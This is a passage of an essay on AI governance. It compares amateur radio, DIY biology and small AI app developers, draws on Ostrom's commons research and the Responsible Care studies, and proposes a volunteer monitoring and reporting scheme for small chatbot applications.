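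The European Union's AI Act defines "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. The term includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free. A small developer who publishes an app built on GPT is therefore probably the app's legal provider, although OpenAI supplies the model. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

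For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty falls on the app's provider, who since 2 August 2026 must make sure people can tell they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A line at the top of the page should be enough. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes. The Act's heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include those that decide school admissions or evaluate learning outcomes. A helper that gives hints is unlikely to count as high-risk, but adding a feature that grades the children might change that.

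Small firms get some relief in Europe. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €100,000 could face at most €3,000. California's law has no comparable reduction for small firms. Small firms in Europe also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under an authority's supervision.

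Regulators occasionally pursue small AI services. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to deceive people. One of its tools wrote product reviews from a few words of input and added specific details the customer hadn't supplied. According to the FTC, some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Rytr agreed to an order barring it from selling any service for generating reviews.

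The FTC set that order aside in December 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was its chairman. The FTC said the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

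## How the three communities compare

In all three communities, some people work alone with technology that can affect strangers. Hams often notice one another's mistakes, and DIY biologists who share a laboratory may too, but small AI developers seldom see what goes wrong in someone else's application. Research on shared pastures and on chemical companies helps explain why this difference matters.

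### Ostrom's conditions

A herder who puts one more cow on a shared pasture keeps the profit, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that this would ruin any resource held in common. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had avoided such ruin, some for centuries, by making and enforcing their own rules.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the eight conditions that Ostrom found in groups that lasted:

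- It is clear who belongs to the group and what they share.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are members or answer to members.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The state accepts the group's right to organise.
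- Large systems have several layers, with local groups inside wider ones.

About two-thirds of more than 100 later studies supported these conditions. Ostrom also found that people who don't know one another and can't communicate tend to overuse a shared resource, much as Hardin predicted.

Amateur radio meets most of the conditions. *Polycentric Governance in the US Amateur-Radio Community*, by Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues, treats the radio frequencies as the shared resource and the licence examination as the requirement for membership. About nine of the 35 questions in the basic examination concern official or informal rules. Operators can also argue about rule changes, and they sent the FCC more than 3,500 comments over its 2006 decision to drop the Morse code requirement for the highest licence. But only the FCC can formally punish anyone, and one study found that amateur radio accounted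 for 0.1% of its enforcement actions.

Garrido-Merchán applies the conditions to AI resources that groups own or manage together, such as data, computing power and openly released models. Small developers who build on a hosted model share no such resource. Each rents access separately, and the provider writes the rules. OpenAI does escalate its penalties, but developers have no part in monitoring or in deciding the penalties.

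### Responsible Care

A group can also share a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

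Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so, and a board member described the approach as persuasion without force behind it.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than non-members. It used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. The programme had about 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

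The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, counting a pound of the most toxic chemicals 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and calculated how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a company as improving if its plants did better against their predictions than the year before.

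Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, perhaps because companies with poor records had the most to gain from joining. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme helped members improve, but it doesn't firmly show that the programme slowed them down.

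The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Without the comparison with non-members, people could easily have credited Responsible Care with the reduction.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory institute twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant. The regulator carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can find out how members behave and penalise them.

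Outside checks alone may not be enough. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that companies could choose their own auditors, a weakness von Knebel points out in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI.

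These results come from chemical companies, so they can't show how hobbyists would respond to a code of conduct. But a code for small AI developers would also lack an effective penalty, since nobody could expel a hobbyist from a group they would mind leaving. If signing it earned a badge, careless developers would have good reason to sign too.

### The comparison

The radio column describes the United States.

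| | Amateur radio | DIY biology | Small AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Examination and licence | Safety orientation in many shared laboratories; often nothing at home | An account, a payment method and a ticked box |
| Identity | Call sign linked to a public name and address | Known to the laboratory; a supplier may have only an unchecked business name | Known, at best, to the provider; often hidden from end users and other developers |
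| Visibility to peers | Anyone in range can listen | High in a shared laboratory, low at home | Conversations are private, but outsiders can test public applications |
| Who is harmed by a fault | Other hams, and sometimes emergency services | Usually the experimenter first; possibly the public | End users and people whose data the application holds |
| What members stand to lose together | Usable frequencies and permission to use them | Public tolerance, access to materials and freedom from stricter laws | Easy access to models, though few may see it as shared |
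| Who can cut a person off | The FCC | Laboratory organisers and suppliers; regulators in some countries | The provider, gateway, app store or hosting company |
| How easily that person goes elsewhere | Hard to do legally | Fairly easy at home, if they can get materials | Often very easy, through another provider or an open model |
| Authority behind the norms | The FCC | Laboratory rules, with laws that vary by country | The provider's contract, and laws on some uses |

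The communities differ most in who suffers from a fault. A ham with a badly adjusted transmitter spoils other hams' conversations. Those hams hear the problem, know what a good signal sounds like and want the interference to stop. When a chatbot gives a child a dangerous answer, other developers don't see it and aren't harmed by it, and the child may not recognise that it is dangerous.

Developers can't solve this by listening to one another's users. Amateur radio rules generally forbid encryption, partly so that nobody can hide prohibited messages, but people expect a conversation with a chatbot to be private. Hams also had a reason to be discreet that developers reading end users' conversations don't have. Haring explains that a ham who gossiped about another could expect retaliation, because each had heard the other's secrets.

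The communities also differ in how much contact newcomers have with experienced people. In the 1950s the Los Angeles area had more than 30 radio clubs, and *CQ* magazine urged clubs to make "good hams" of new licence holders. In a shared laboratory, a beginner works beside someone who has done the experiment before. A person can build on a hosted model and publish the result without meeting another developer.

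This probably has more to do with the setting than the kind of people involved. *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation* compares hams, internet hackers and users of commercial wireless, and points out that they may be neighbours or even the same person. A careful ham who vibe-codes an app at the weekend has no examination to pass and no other hams listening.

Suppliers matter in both biology and AI because they control something the hobbyist can't easily make. An AI provider can notice misuse more easily because it receives every request, while a DNA company doesn't see what happens after delivery. But a biologist who loses a supplier may move to a shared laboratory with rules, while an AI developer may switch to an open model that no provider monitors. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar point. It rates self-regulation by providers as the weakest of four ways to govern models in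 use, because it can't bind a provider that stays out or a person who runs a model independently.

Small AI developers do all depend on the provider's tolerance. After the trouble with AI Dungeon, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses for all its customers. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry instead of on the firm at fault, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. The temptation must be greater for someone who has never met the other developers.

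### A volunteer monitor for AI applications

Most proposals to borrow from older forms of self-regulation concern professionals or large AI companies. Sharma (2025) would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products and make the profession police itself. The licence would test people before they could build, but it might not cover free products such as a homework helper, and it would shut out most vibe coders. The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* considers a body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Accredited evaluators would test the most advanced models.

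Volunteer monitoring is a closer match for small applications, because ham radio monitors check people they don't employ and leave punishment to someone else. *Dual Governance* (2023) supports safety tools made by the public but raises the question of who would punish the offenders they identify. For AI applications, the model provider could. Monitors of AI applications would need four things that ham monitors already have in some form.

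A public register would list each application's purpose, its intended ages, the model it uses and a way to contact the developer. The application would display its entry number, much as a ham radio operator announces a call sign. The provider could keep the developer's real name and forward messages, so that a teenager who makes a chatbot wouldn't have to publish a home address. Registration should not count as approval, or it would become the kind of badge that attracted polluters to Responsible Care.

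*AI Regulation* warns that registers of AI systems face problems of volume and evasion, and that the criteria for registration may not match the risk. A voluntary register would certainly miss the worst developers. A provider could start by registering applications for children, or an app builder could create an entry whenever someone publishes an app.

OpenAI's policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a volunteer needs written permission that specifies what is allowed. The permission could cover asking a chatbot hostile questions from a test account, but not opening real users' records. The developer must also agree, because they pay for the replies. At the prices used earlier for the homework helper, fifty questions would cost the parent about 33 cents.

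Testing could also get the parent banned, because a monitor who asks the helper about dangerous chemistry looks to OpenAI like a pupil asking the same thing. OpenAI could give monitors their own safety identifiers so that its systems recognise their requests as tests. This would work only if the parent's program passes the identifiers on, which many small applications may not do.

The radio scheme gives ARRL an agreed route to the FCC, so it doesn't have to send the monitors' cases through the online complaint process. An AI provider could likewise accept reports in bulk, which OpenAI's form for custom GPTs didn't allow. It could also confirm receipt and tell the monitors what it did, while still making the final decision itself.

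Developers would usually get a notice before a penalty. Suppose a monitor finds that the homework helper explains how to make a toxic gas. The monitor records the question, answer, date and model, and a colleague repeats the test. The parent then gets a notice describing the fault and perhaps two weeks to correct it. If the helper fails again, the monitors refer the case to the provider. They would go straight to the provider if children were in immediate danger or the application was exposing personal data.

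People take a notice more seriously if they know what could follow. In 2021 an amateur radio operator in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, applied to renew his licence, and the FCC told him it would hold up the application while it reviewed complaints from monitors. He withdrew the application and lost the right to transmit, according to ARRL.

Somebody would also have to select and train the monitors. CQ Newsroom's *ARRL Seeking Volunteer Monitors* (2019) reports that radio applicants had to be able to use state-of-the-art receiving equipment. AI monitors would need experience testing models and would have to declare any competing product, since a report could remove a rival from the market. No organisation is an obvious equivalent of the League. A provider could fund such an organisation but shouldn't choose its monitors, given what happened when chemical companies chose their auditors.

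### What outside testers already do

PIRG's toy tests, the custom GPT study and the scans for open databases were all monitoring by outsiders. King and Lenox name the press and campaign groups among the possible "informed outsiders", because publicity can get customers or regulators involved.

These testers have no register, so they find applications by searching shops, app stores and web domains. They often can't find out who made an application, and they can't be sure that anyone will act on their reports. OpenAI acted quickly after PIRG's report on Kumma, but most of the custom GPTs that the Madrid team reported stayed available. A talking teddy bear attracts news coverage that a homework helper with thirty users probably wouldn't.

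Public disclosure is also a poor substitute for private notice, because a hobbyist may learn of a fault no sooner than the people who want to exploit it. An agreement could give developers a set time to fix ordinary faults before they are published, and a shorter time for emergencies.

### Millions of strangers

Millions of developers who have never met aren't a community, and Ostrom's work suggests that strangers who can't communicate will struggle to cooperate. *Modular Politics* (2020) concludes from earlier research that sophisticated, democratic self-government is possible in online communities but "difficult and rare".

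Online groups can form safety norms quickly. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes how hundreds of newcomers joined Just One Giant Lab's chat every few days in spring 2020. One participant feared "not necessarily evil doers, but incompetent doers", which would also describe many careless AI developers. The platform still had biosafety guidelines within weeks, partly because its board was experienced. Of the 31 people interviewed, 25 also had earlier experience of DIY biology. AI developers could similarly draw on experienced people, but only where they already gather.

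Monitoring could therefore start with one app store, one app builder's showcase or one large Discord server, each with its own volunteers and an agreement with the provider. This resembles Ostrom's last condition, local groups inside a wider system. Such monitoring wouldn't reach a developer who doesn't join any of these communities and shares their app through a private link.

Even so, the number of developers is a problem. The League allows at most 250 monitors, or one for every group of nearly 3,000 hams. At that rate, the 8.5 million people who build on Google's models each month would need almost 3,000 monitors. Fewer might be enough, because many of those developers never publish anything and software can do much of the testing, as the Madrid team showed. People would still have to check the results and write to developers.

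### Money

Amateur radio rules keep business off the bands, while many small developers hope to earn a living. A developer may lose customers by making a companion chatbot less affectionate, whereas a ham who fixes a transmitter loses an evening. The provider also has a commercial interest, since it loses revenue from every account it bans and the user may go to a competitor.

Businesses can regulate themselves, as the nuclear operators did, but those operators faced little competition and had a powerful regulator behind them. Small AI developers face heavy competition, so they would need a credible penalty more than ham radio operators do. The plan would probably suit AI hobbyists best, since they have less money at stake and may welcome free testing.

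### The speed of change

A radio that meets the rules will usually still meet them months later, but a chatbot test result soon goes out of date because the provider can update the model, or the developer can edit the system prompt, overnight. Von Knebel quotes an industry representative who said that a programme like Responsible Care needs reviewing every five to seven years and admitted that the association had let it "go stale" in the late 1990s. OpenAI introduced its review of applications, abolished it and brought in a different approval rule within about six years.

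Monitors could record the date and model with every result and repeat their tests when the model or the application changes. The rules would also need regular revision. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that more effective programmes have forums where members discuss and create new rules. Small developers currently lack such forums.

Some duties change much more slowly than the software. Whichever model the homework helper uses, someone still has to keep the children's questions private and respond to a child in distress.
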